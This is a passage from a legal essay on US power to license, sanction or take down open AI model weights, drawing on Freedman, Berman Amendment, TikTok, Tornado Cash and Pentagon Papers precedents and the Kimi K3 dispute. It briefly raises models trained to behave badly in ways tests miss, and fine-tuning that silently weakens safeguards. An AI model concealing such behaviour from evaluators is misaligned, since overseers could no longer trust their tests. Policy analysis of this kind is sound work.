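| A prompt decision | *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990) | A deadline that still applies when BIS consults other agencies |
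| Access to a court | *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) | A quick hearing on whether the refusal was justified |
| The burden on the government | *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) | BIS, not the developer, has to prove its case |

BIS could provide the first two by regulation. Congress would probably have to pass a law to provide access to a court, because ECRA gives developers no ordinary way to ask a judge whether BIS has misjudged a model. The encryption rules in *Bernstein* also lacked this access.

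It is less certain that the government must always carry the burden. In *FW/PBS*, which concerned licences for adult businesses, the lead opinion excused the city from going to court first because a business whose livelihood depends on a licence has a strong incentive to sue. A large AI company has a similar incentive, but a university group that gives its model away might drop the project rather than sue, much as some cryptographers censored themselves in the 1990s.

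With all four safeguards, a developer might apply on 1 March and give BIS a copy of the model to test. BIS would have to approve or refuse by 31 March and, if it refused, file a case in court by 7 April. The judge would rule by 7 May. If BIS missed a deadline, the developer could post the weights. The whole process would take less than ten weeks, compared with the nearly two years that Defense Distributed waited for the State Department's answer about its gun files.

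The government's current practice falls far short of this. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes a "de facto" licensing system for AI models under a framework that the Trump administration had not published by mid-October. Outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered or who had access to it. EFF made a similar complaint about the order against Anthropic, arguing that export controls are especially suspect when the government imposes them without clear and fair standards.

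Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment safeguards regardless. This is sensible because, if courts later decide that weights are speech, they could strike down a whole system that lacks safeguards, even where BIS was right about the danger of a particular model. Including the safeguards would lose the government only a few weeks on each application if courts decide that weights are not speech.

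Mark (2025) is also cautious, concluding in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that the First Amendment may protect algorithms or outputs to some degree without ruling out regulation. The institute that hosted the project calls the analysis a starting point.

Safeguards would not make a rule constitutional if it covers too many models, and they would make the system harder to run. To defend a refusal, BIS would have to give a judge evidence of what the model can do, including evidence that might help an attacker. Courts have ways to hear secret evidence, but the developer would need to see enough of it to respond.

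## Can sanctions or import rules reach weights published abroad?

Export law barely applies to weights that a foreign company publishes abroad. Sanctions law is broader, but Congress exempted "informational materials" from the emergency powers behind most sanctions, and the exemption may protect weights. The government has much firmer powers over the company that trained the model. By early December 2026 it had used some of them against Chinese developers, but private Americans could still download the developers' published models.

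### Why export law fits badly

If an engineer in Ohio downloads weights that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI trained and posted in China, the download is an import, but the EAR regulate exports. In July 2026, American officials still floated export controls on Chinese models, which Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) called a "puzzling idea".

Unpublished weights from abroad can still be subject to the EAR in three situations:

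- The file is in the United States. If the engineer fine-tunes the Chinese model and keeps the new weights private, sending them to a colleague in Canada is an export.
- The weights incorporate more than a minimum share of controlled American software or technology, usually 25% by value, or 10% for a few heavily sanctioned countries.
- BIS has claimed them as the "direct product" of American technology. The January 2025 rule did this for some weights that met entry 4E091 and that developers had trained abroad on advanced chips covered by the EAR. The provision has had nothing to cover since BIS removed the entry.

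Publication takes the weights out of the EAR in all three situations, because the exclusion for published material applies to items of any origin.

Officials also accused Moonshot of distilling its Kimi K3 model from Anthropic's Fable 5 by training it on Fable's answers. Even if Moonshot did this, BIS would struggle to bring K3 under the EAR on that ground. K3 contains none of Fable's weights, so BIS would have to show that the answers were controlled technology and accounted for enough of K3's value. Moonshot has since published K3 in any case.

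### Could import rules do better?

Just Security suggests that an American company with a complaint about stolen intellectual property should take it to the International Trade Commission, an agency that can block infringing imports. This option is mostly unavailable for downloads. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a firm in Pakistan had sent digital models of patients' teeth over the internet to Texas, where an affiliate used them to make dental aligners. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the Commission's decisions, held that the Commission's power over imported "articles" covers material things, not electronic transmissions. The Commission could block weights shipped on hard drives, but few people would import a model that way.

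A Commerce Department programme under Executive Order 13873 (2019) looks more promising. It lets the department prohibit Americans from acquiring, importing, installing or using information technology from companies under a foreign adversary's control. According to Harvard Law Review, the order was a poor basis for the Fable restrictions because it was aimed at imports, but that aim is an advantage when the weights are published abroad. In 2024 the department used the programme to stop Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from selling software to Americans or updating the copies they already had.

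Since the order covers use, it could in principle apply even to someone who runs a Chinese model at home (Act 4). But Kaspersky had American customers and an update service that officials could cut off, while a developer that posts weights for free may have neither. The order relies on the same emergency-powers law as most sanctions, so that law's exemption for informational materials limits it too.

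### Emergency powers and the Berman Amendment

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President act against an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad after declaring a national emergency. The President can then freeze property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest, and prohibit transactions involving it. The Treasury usually applies these powers to named people and companies. Once it blocks a company, Americans generally may not pay it, sell to it or sign contracts with it.

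In 1988, after the government had seized books and magazines from embargoed countries, Congress added an exemption named after Representative Howard Berman, which it widened in 1994. Under the exemption, the President may not use the act to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "any information or informational materials". The exemption applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission", and whether or not the transaction is commercial. Its examples include publications, films, photographs, compact disks, CD-ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds.

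The exemption does not cover certain exports that the government controls for reasons such as national security or nonproliferation, but it has no matching exception for imports. If weights are informational materials, an imported Chinese model could therefore have more protection from emergency powers than an exported American one.

Under the Treasury's regulations, the exemption covers only material that is complete when the transaction takes place. A published weights file meets that condition. The exemption would not protect an American bank that paid a sanctioned laboratory to train a new model for it.

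### The TikTok cases

In August 2020 President Trump used the emergency-powers law to order a ban on transactions with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok. The Commerce Department then listed what it would prohibit: from September, American app stores could not offer the app or its updates, and from November, American companies could not supply the hosting and other internet services that kept it running. The list did not directly forbid anyone to post or watch videos.

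On 27 September, hours before the first restriction began, Judge Carl Nichols in Washington, DC, blocked it in *TikTok v. Trump*. The government argued that it was regulating business services, not speech. Nichols answered that the Berman Amendment also rules out indirect regulation, and that the ban would stop Americans from exchanging videos, photographs and other informational materials with people abroad. In October, Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania blocked the November restrictions on similar grounds in *Marland v. Trump*, a case brought by three TikTok creators. Nichols also blocked them in December. President Biden revoked the order in 2021, before any appeals court had ruled.

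Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, expects an emergency ban on a free model file to run into the same exemption. The rulings help developers, but they were preliminary, came from trial judges, and protected the videos rather than the app's code. A developer could not easily compare a model's answers to the videos, because TikTok carried material between Americans and people abroad, whereas a model running in Ohio generates its answers there and nobody imports them. The developer would have to show that the weights themselves are informational materials.

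If they are, the TikTok rulings would matter most for hosts. Sharma (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that the Trump administration was reportedly considering an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. That order would target continued offering (Act 2), much as the 2020 TikTok restrictions targeted app stores and hosting companies. If the President issued it under the emergency-powers law, a judge could treat it as an indirect ban on importing the weights.

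### Are weights informational materials?

The exemption's wording gives developers a better argument than the First Amendment does. It covers "any information", so a court would not have to find that weights express a message or that anyone can read them. BIS listed weights as technology, which is a kind of information under the EAR, so it would be awkward for the government to deny that they are information in order to ban their import. Congress also made clear that its list of examples is incomplete, and the list includes CD-ROMs, which often carried software in 1994.

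The government would answer that people read, watch or listen to nearly everything on the list, while they run weights on a computer to get work done. A CD-ROM is only a medium, so its presence on the list does not prove that every program on one is exempt. The Treasury's regulations also exclude exports of software subject to the EAR from the exemption. Published software usually isn't subject to the EAR, so the exemption could still cover it.

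The government could also point to Kaspersky's antivirus software. If every useful file counts as information, the President could not use emergency powers against a hostile company's antivirus program, and a judge may doubt that Congress intended that. A court could avoid this result by protecting finished files that anyone may copy, including open weights, but not products that their makers keep updating and operating.

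No court has decided whether sanctions or import rules can reach weights published abroad. Legion LegalTech raised the question in its 2026 lawsuit over Fable, but dropped the case. The text of the law probably favours the developer, but a judge worried about dangerous models would have some room to disagree. Sharma writes that a true ban on downloads "may not even be lawful".

### Tornado Cash: code that nobody could own

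A second limit on emergency powers comes from a case about Tornado Cash, which mixes cryptocurrency payments from many users so that outsiders cannot easily tell who paid whom. It runs on "smart contracts", programs on a shared public ledger that act automatically when someone sends them money. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up the power to change or remove many of these programs.

The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, partly because North Korean hackers had laundered stolen money through it. Six users sued. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit ruled that the Treasury could not block Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs, because they were not "property". Judge Don Willett reasoned that property is something people can own and that an owner can keep others from using it, but nobody, including the developers, could keep anyone from using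 these programs.

The Treasury had also argued that the programs counted as contracts or services, which its regulations include in "property". Willett rejected both arguments. A contract needs at least two parties who agree, and here there was no second party. A service involves someone doing something for someone else, whereas users operated these programs for themselves. He recognised that criminals could exploit technology nobody controls, but thought updating the 1977 statute was Congress's job. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

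Published weights are similar in that Moonshot cannot recall copies of K3 or choose who receives the next one. A developer or host could cite *Van Loon* to argue that training K3 does not make a copy on an American computer Moonshot's property.

Model weights are only partly comparable to the Tornado Cash programs. Those programs ran on a network that no one could switch off, but each copy of a model's weights is on a machine that somebody owns. A host such as Hugging Face can delete its copy or refuse to serve it. The ruling also did not protect programs that the developers could still change, and it binds courts only in the Fifth Circuit's three states. It interpreted one word in the statute and did not apply the Berman Amendment or the First Amendment.

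Sharma reports that K3's licence also requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. If the Treasury blocked Moonshot, a large American host might be unable to sign that agreement or pay for it, and would then have to stop hosting K3 or breach the licence. A small company that needs no agreement could keep hosting K3. The large host could reply that the Berman Amendment exempts commercial deals over existing informational materials, but that again depends on whether weights count as such materials.

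The Treasury has accepted that it can sanction a project without banning copies of its published code. After the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, the code-sharing site GitHub took down the project's source code. In September 2022 the Treasury said that the sanctions did not generally stop Americans from copying the open-source code, posting it for others to view, or teaching with it. This guidance does not bind courts, and it concerned source code that people read, not model weights.

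### What Congress could do

The Berman Amendment limits only what the President may do under the emergency-powers law. Congress could ban Chinese weights with a new statute, subject to the First Amendment.

Senator Josh Hawley proposed an import ban in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which Congress did not pass, would have banned imports of AI technology and intellectual property developed in China, exports of American AI technology to China, and joint research with many Chinese institutions. Violators would have faced ECRA's penalties. The import ban had no exception for published material, so it could have covered a student who downloaded DeepSeek's weights for a class.

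In 2024, Congress made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to distribute TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law, mainly because the Chinese government could obtain data on 170 million American users. That reason would not support a ban on open weights, because a model that someone downloads and runs offline sends nothing back to China. Congress would need a different reason, such as the model's ability to help hackers or the risk that its developer had trained it to behave badly in ways that tests miss.

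A developer's American users could rely on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law requiring the post office to hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. Americans therefore have some right to receive foreign publications, though that right covers weights only if they are speech or a means of receiving speech.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

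Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and posted the weights on 27 July. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* relayed an Axios report of 20 July that the administration was again considering a ban, because of concerns about cybersecurity. Two days later, according to Stout, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had distilled Fable on an industrial scale and had used export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations could follow. (The Entity List names foreign parties to which Americans may not export specified items without a licence.)

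Moonshot denied distilling other companies' models. Just Security quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought Fable was unlikely to have contributed to K3 because Anthropic had released it only five weeks before Moonshot announced K3.

Even if the accusations were true, the misconduct was in how Moonshot obtained Fable's answers and used the chips, and Americans who downloaded K3 had no part in it. The officials also had little hope of stopping the first posting. The weights were not yet public on 22 July, but Moonshot could post them from China regardless of what American hosts did.

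In an open letter published on 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a group of companies opposed "premature restrictions on open models". By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. The signatories conceded that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that the government should address unlawful copying of closed models through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly 200 startups warned in a separate letter that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would put hundreds of startups out of business.

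Many signatories build on open models or sell the chips and cloud services that run them, so they had commercial reasons to object. Anthropic, which competes with those models, did not sign. Just Security reports that Anthropic opposed a blanket ban on open weights but wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models and measures against distillation by Chinese companies.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, would ban any model that fails a safety test, wherever it came from. He points out that American law can reach the hosts and cloud companies that most people would use to get it. He is right about jurisdiction, but the government would still need a statute that authorises the ban, and the TikTok rulings make the emergency-powers law a risky basis for one.

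### What the government had adopted by December 2026

None of the broad proposals had become law. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China published a joint report. They found that Chinese open-weight models were "already widely used across the American economy", and recommended building an American alternative, finding out which models companies run, and penalising illicit extraction from American models.

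| Measure | Target | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on weights already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List entry for Zhipu | Developer | In force since January 2025 | None |
| Limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips | Developers | In force since 19 November 2026 | None |
| Removal of DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems | Government use | Law since December 2025 | Bars them from those systems |
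| China FIREWALL Act | Government use and purchasing | Bill | Would bar federal agencies from using covered models |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Pentagon use and purchasing | Bill | Would bar the Pentagon from using models from ten named companies |
| Liability for American hosts | Distribution | Reported proposal | Would discourage hosting |
| Hawley's import ban | The technology itself | Bill that Congress did not pass | Would have banned downloads from China |

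The case of Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, shows that an Entity List entry does little to restrict published files. An American company needs a licence to send Zhipu unpublished technology that is subject to the EAR, but an American can still download Zhipu's weights. Zhipu has also released more models since it was listed. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology called Zhipu's newest model, from 2026, the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date.

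The restrictions on government use have a stronger legal basis. The Atlantic Council points out that the government can decline to buy a product without barring private companies from running public weights. Sharma finds that every restriction Congress has enacted works through government purchasing.

Such restrictions can still affect private companies. Under the FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced in October, an American company could not sell federal agencies software that relies on a restricted Chinese model. Section 1651 would also cover "derivative models", including those made by fine-tuning or distilling a restricted one. A contractor would have to know where its model came from, even if the model had been changed and renamed several times. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) describes the two versions of the defence bill that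 existed in mid-October, one from the full House and one from a Senate committee. Congress had not finished the bill by early December.

The November rule on remote access affects models that Chinese laboratories have yet to train. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) describes it as blocking Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely. Moonshot usually puts out a major release about every six months, but it expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Anyone who already has K3 can keep running it.

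## Can a government restrict weights that everyone already has?

A government can partly restrict weights that everyone already has. A new rule could lawfully stop American websites from offering the weights in future, even if the original posting was legal. It could not be used to punish that posting, and it would do almost nothing about copies already on other people's computers. US courts have never held that the government always loses its power over information once enough people have it. Whether wide availability defeats a restriction depends mainly on the harm the law is meant to prevent.

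Suppose an American company posts a model's weights on 1 March under a permissive licence, and people in dozens of countries download them. In June, researchers find that the model is as good at hacking as the best closed models. On 1 July, BIS amends section 734.7 so that the weights are subject to the EAR again, requires a licence to export them, and defines public posting as an export.

The government may well not learn of such a danger until after release. MacCarthy says the government's review of AI risks leaves out open-weight models, partly because of a campaign led by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association.

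### What the July rule could do about March

The Constitution forbids *ex post facto* laws, which punish people for acts that were legal at the time, so the company's managers could not go to prison for the March posting. BIS could not fine the company for it either. In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs express permission from Congress to make retroactive rules, and nothing in ECRA plainly gives BIS that permission.

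But if the company's page still offers the file on 2 July, each download from abroad would be a new export. The company and any other American host would have to take the file down or get a licence.

If Congress banned possession of a model, the bar on retroactive punishment would probably not protect people who had downloaded it before the ban, even if they only kept their copies. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), a man in Georgia had lawfully bought liquor for his home before the state banned possessing it. The Supreme Court upheld the seizure of the liquor because the law applied to keeping it after the ban, not to buying it before.

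In 2018 the federal firearms bureau classified bump stocks, which let a semi-automatic rifle fire much faster, as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. The Supreme Court rejected the rule in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) because bump stocks did not fit the statute's definition of a machine gun, not because owners had bought them lawfully. BIS would face a similar risk if it stretched "export" to cover keeping a file at home.

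The government also has to give fair notice of what it forbids. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings that broadcasters had violated indecency rules, because the FCC had adopted its stricter policy only after the broadcasts. If a rule covered "any model with dangerous hacking abilities", hosts would not know which weights it applied to, because they cannot run expensive tests on every file they store. BIS could solve this by naming the models and publishing digital fingerprints of the files, though attackers could also use the list to learn which files to look for.

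BIS has already written one rule that covers files published before it took effect. The exception for gun files in section 734.7(c) has no starting date, so it appears to cover files that had been online since 2013. The rule gave BIS no new way to remove those files from foreign sites.

### When newspapers had the information

In the Pentagon Papers case, several newspapers had already printed parts of the secret history by the time the Supreme Court ruled in June 1971. Justice Byron White, in an opinion that Justice Potter Stewart joined, doubted that an injunction would help, because much of the threatened damage had already happened and many unauthorised people had the documents. But he warned that the newspapers might still face criminal charges. In his view, the spread of the documents weakened the case for an injunction but did not make publication lawful. The other justices in the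 majority relied mainly on the First Amendment and on the fact that no statute authorised the injunction.

In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren stopped *The Progressive* from printing Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb, although Morland had worked without access to classified documents. Warren concluded that the article contained important concepts that were not publicly available. A researcher then found reports on thermonuclear weapons on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, but Warren refused to lift the order because officials had declassified the reports by mistake.

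In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information as the magazine's article. The Justice Department dropped the case the next day because it no longer had a practical reason to continue, and the magazine published the article. No court held that Hansen's letter had ended the government's legal power to block publication.

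These two cases give the company in the example a good argument against an emergency order to take down its weights, but a much weaker one against a published rule that BIS enforces with fines.

### When availability counts against the law itself

*Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989) goes further. A sheriff's department accidentally left a rape victim's full name in a report in its press room, and a trainee reporter copied it. The newspaper printed the name, which violated a Florida statute, and a jury awarded the victim $100,000. The Supreme Court overturned the award, holding that when a newspaper lawfully obtains truthful information about a matter of public significance, the state may punish publication only to serve an interest "of the highest order".

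The Court reasoned partly that punishing the press for repeating publicly available information is unlikely to protect anyone's privacy. The information's availability therefore counted against holding the press liable, not just against an injunction. But availability was not a complete defence, and the Court declined to hold that truthful publication is always protected.

In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), which is sometimes cited for the same point, the Supreme Court ruled for a radio host who had played a tape of an illegally recorded phone call between two teachers' union officials. The Court relied on different grounds, namely that the host had taken no part in the recording and that the call concerned a public dispute. It would probably have ruled the same way if he had been the first person to make the tape public. The Court expressly left open whether the same protection would apply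 to trade secrets.

*Bartnicki* could help a host that innocently receives stolen weights, provided that a court treats the weights as speech. The company's March release involved no theft, so *Florida Star* is the more useful precedent, although a file of numbers is hard to describe as truthful information about a public issue. The company has a better argument in the Court's reasoning about effectiveness. In *Junger*, the Sixth Circuit similarly required the government to show that its rule would reduce a real harm. If a court reviewed the July rule under that standard, BIS would need evidence that removing the file from American websites still reduced a real harm.

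### One program, two answers

The clearest comparison is DeCSS, the program for unlocking DVDs at issue in *Corley*. It appeared online in October 1999 and spread quickly. Its opponents challenged it under two different laws, and wide copying defeated only one of those challenges.

The DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed the encryption system used on DVDs, sued Andrew Bunner and many others for posting DeCSS, arguing that the program revealed its trade secrets. The California Supreme Court held in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003) that an order protecting a genuine trade secret would not violate the First Amendment. The case then returned to a lower appeals court, which ruled for Bunner in 2004. That court found no evidence of any remaining secret to protect, because so many people already had the program when the association asked for the order.

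That restriction failed because the information was already available, but it rested on trade secret law, which protects only secret information. The court also noted that posting something online does not always destroy its secrecy. A file that appears briefly on an obscure site may stay unknown to the people who would want it.

In New York, the film studios relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which applies whether or not a program is secret. Corley's side argued that an order against him would be futile because the program was already all over the internet. Judge Lewis Kaplan rejected this argument in 2000, reasoning that a futility defence would give anyone who feared an injunction a reason to encourage others to break the law too. He also barred Corley from knowingly linking to other sites that offered the program, and the Second Circuit upheld the order.

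The government could describe the purpose of the July rule either way. If BIS wanted to keep the model from China's intelligence services, the rule would be like the claim in *Bunner*, because those services surely had a copy by the end of March. If BIS wanted to reduce the number of people who could easily break into networks, the rule would be more like the ban on DeCSS, because each new download might give that ability to someone who lacked it, no matter how many people already had the file.

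The second purpose is legally stronger. It also requires evidence that some would-be attackers would not find the file elsewhere.

*Posey* also gives BIS some support. In that case, the Ninth Circuit let the government restrict exports of data that was public in the United States, although the case did not involve a public download page.

### Files that the law forbids people to share or keep

Some files stay illegal no matter how widely they have spread, the best-known being sexual images of children. The Supreme Court held in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) that the First Amendment does not protect these images, and in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) it upheld a ban on possessing them even at home. It had refused to allow such a ban for ordinary obscenity in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969).

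No one can recall images of child sexual abuse from the internet, but courts still enforce the laws against them. The images record the abuse of a real child and continue to harm that child as they circulate, so wider circulation strengthens the case for enforcement. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on realistic images made without any real child, because the danger that viewers might later commit crimes was not enough to justify it.

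The table compares the main reasons for banning uncontrollable files and shows whether each would support a ban on weights that a developer lawfully posted.

| What the law restricts | Why | Does the reason carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Making, sharing or keeping sexual images of real children | Making the image harms a child, and circulation adds to the harm | No, for an ordinary model |
| Sharing pirated films | Each copy may cost the owner a sale | No; the owner of the weights gave permission |
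| Distributing programs that unlock DVDs | Each copy lets another person unlock discs | Largely, if the weights add a dangerous ability |
| Teaching someone to make a bomb for a planned attack | The teacher intends or knows of the crime | Only if the person sharing the weights intends or knows of a crime |

The law on bomb-making is a reason not to overstate the government's power. Since 1999, it has been a federal crime to distribute instructions for making explosives or weapons of mass destruction, but only if the distributor intends someone to use them for a violent federal crime or knows that a particular recipient plans to. Congress did not ban the instructions themselves, which had long been available in books. A similar law for weights would apply to someone who gave a model to a known ransomware gang, but not to the company that released the model publicly or a student who shared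 it with classmates.

A ban on possessing weights is easiest to defend for a model with no substantial lawful use. In 2025 the British government introduced a bill to make it a crime to possess an AI tool made or adapted to generate sexual images of children. The bill defines those tools by their criminal purpose, whereas the model in the example also writes software, summarises documents and helps defenders find flaws. *Examining Anthropic's Proposals for Regulating Open AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorised security testing among the legitimate professional uses of open models. A court would have to weigh those uses against the danger, which it does not have to do for images of abuse.

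### What the July rule could reach

The answer differs for each of the four acts.

| Act | What a rule could lawfully cover | What officials could enforce |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First posting | New models and new versions, but not the March posting | Compliance by American developers |
| 2. Continued offering | Downloads after the rule takes effect | Removal from American hosts |
| 3. Copying by third parties | Transfers abroad, and fine-tuned versions if the rule includes them | Removal of public copies from American sites; very few private transfers |
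| 4. Possession or use | Almost nothing under an export rule; perhaps more under a new statute | Limits on commercial services; very little against private copies |

The second column assumes that the rule survives a First Amendment challenge. Even a valid rule would achieve only what the third column shows.

**Hosts.** An American repository would probably remove a named file within hours, as Anthropic did with its own models in June 2026. The host might invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally prevents courts from treating websites as the publishers of what their users upload. Section 230 does not protect against federal criminal charges, so a host that wilfully ignored the rule could still be prosecuted. It is less clear whether Section 230 would block a civil fine from BIS.

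Foreign hosts are much harder to restrict. BIS could claim that a Chinese site's downloads to users in Brazil were unlicensed reexports of an American model, and could put the site's owner on the Entity List. That might deter an owner that needed American chips or software, but it would do little to deter a group of volunteers sharing the file directly between their computers.

Meta's experience with the first LLaMA model in 2023 shows how little a takedown can do. Meta gave the weights only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted them on a public file-sharing network. Meta later used a copyright notice to make GitHub remove a program for downloading the weights, but people kept sharing and adapting them. Meta also had an advantage that the company in the example would not have, because it had never authorised public release.

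Fine-tuned versions would quickly become the larger problem. Developers had built at least 100,000 models on Meta's Llama series by early 2025, according to Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*. A ban on one file would miss nearly all of these models, while a ban on everything derived from that file could cover thousands of harmless ones, such as a version a hospital had trained to sort its letters.

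A hosting site could find many of the models derived from the original. Light fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so software that compares the weights can often identify the original model even though the file's hash has changed. Developers also often name the original model on the download page.

Adapters and distilled models would be harder to find or cover than other descendants. People who fine-tune a model often publish only an adapter, a small file of adjustments that a user adds to the original weights. An adapter can turn a harmless copy into a dangerous one while containing none of the restricted weights. A distilled model may have a different architecture from the original, so comparing their weights would not show that one came from the other. BIS would have to write the rule to cover both adapters and distilled models explicitly, and it would need other evidence,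 such as training records, to identify a distilled model.

A descendant's abilities can also differ from the original's. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel warn in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests may not detect the change. Fine-tuning might also remove a dangerous skill. A rule based on ancestry would be easier to enforce than one based on ability, but it would match the danger less closely.

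**Commercial services.** A company that runs the model for paying customers is one of the easiest to enforce rules against in practice, because it has an address, a bank account and usually a contract with a cloud provider. But export law is poorly suited to it, because its customers, like Fable's, never receive the weights. The July rule might stop the company from sending the weights to a data centre in Ireland but still let it sell the model's answers to Irish customers from Virginia. Congress could regulate the service directly, for example by requiring providers to block hacking requests and keep records of attempts. The March release would not prevent this, because such a law would apply to what the company does after July.

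The export rule would change nothing for someone running the model on a computer at home. Even if Congress made possession illegal, officials would need a way to find out who had the file, and normally a warrant to search for it. They could not remotely monitor a model running offline, because it sends no data over the internet. Prosecutors would probably add a possession charge after arresting someone for hacking, but they could already bring the hacking charge, which would carry less legal risk.

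### Would it be worth enforcing?

Whether a rule restricting published weights is lawful is a separate question from whether it would work. A lawful rule might achieve very little, while an unlawful order could be effective if it frightened every American host into removing open models before a judge could stop it. Writers on open weights sometimes merge the two questions. For example, Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains the exclusion of open weights from entry 4E091 by the difficulty of containing them after publication. BIS's main stated reason was that their benefits outweighed their risks. Neither reason would limit BIS's legal power if it later decided to control them.

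Özcan and colleagues doubt that licence terms do much to prevent misuse, citing reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence prohibited military use. A government can impose stronger penalties than a licensor can, but it would have the same difficulty finding out who was using the model.

A 2025 Just Security article makes a broader case against controls on open models. It argues that the controls would end open access by requiring developers to check who their customers are, that foreign users could get around the checks through theft or intermediaries, and that the controls would do little about misuse by Americans. These are good objections to any rule that tries to let some people download a file and keep others out. They apply less to a rule that stops a dangerous model's release altogether, and the article accepts that developers might have to limit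 high-risk models to vetted researchers.

A government's ability to restrict weights that are already public depends largely on how hard the model is to run. A model with 1 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, more than sixty times the 16 gigabytes in a typical laptop. Most people would have to rent that much computing power, and a cloud company could refuse to run a listed model if it knew the customer was using one. A model with 8 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, needs about 4 gigabytes and runs on the laptop. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others, so a single policy on "open weights" would be enforceable against some of them and nearly useless against the rest.

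Removing the model from the main American sites would still prevent some misuse. Many people who might misuse it have little skill or patience, and some would give up if they had to find a working copy and set it up without instructions. But a hospital or a bank would be even more likely to give up, because its lawyers would object and it cannot download software from an anonymous mirror. The users most likely to keep the model would be individuals who did not care about the rule and capable foreign groups that already had it. Mishcon de Reya similarly expects access restrictions in general to favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated actors.

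The best remaining argument for enforcement is that it delays public access to the model's abilities, but the possible delay shrinks quickly after release. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities (reported in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). If that gap held, other developers would release models as capable as the one in the example between July and October. Stopping the March release could have delayed public access by four to seven months. The July rule could delay it by three months at most, and only for people who had not already downloaded the file. Defenders would gain more from learning in March what the model could do than from that delay.

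### Chokepoints and what a ban would involve

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Joe Khawam argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a stage that most of the activity has to pass through and that a few companies control.

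By that test, the copies are the worst place to apply a control, because anyone with a copy can supply everyone else. The first posting is a much better place, but only for a model that is still private. The computing power behind the next model is another good place, because it depends on advanced chips, which come from a few manufacturers and which officials can intercept in transit. Just Security likewise finds that controls on chipmaking equipment still impose real costs and delays. But it doubts that export controls can decide which country leads in AI when people around the world are sharing and adapting open weights.

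Chip controls would not make the model in the example any less dangerous. They could delay a stronger successor from a foreign laboratory and somewhat limit how many copies of a very large model an adversary could run at once. Khawam's argument is therefore a persuasive reason to act earlier in a model's life, but it is much less useful to a government worried about a particular set of weights that has already been released.

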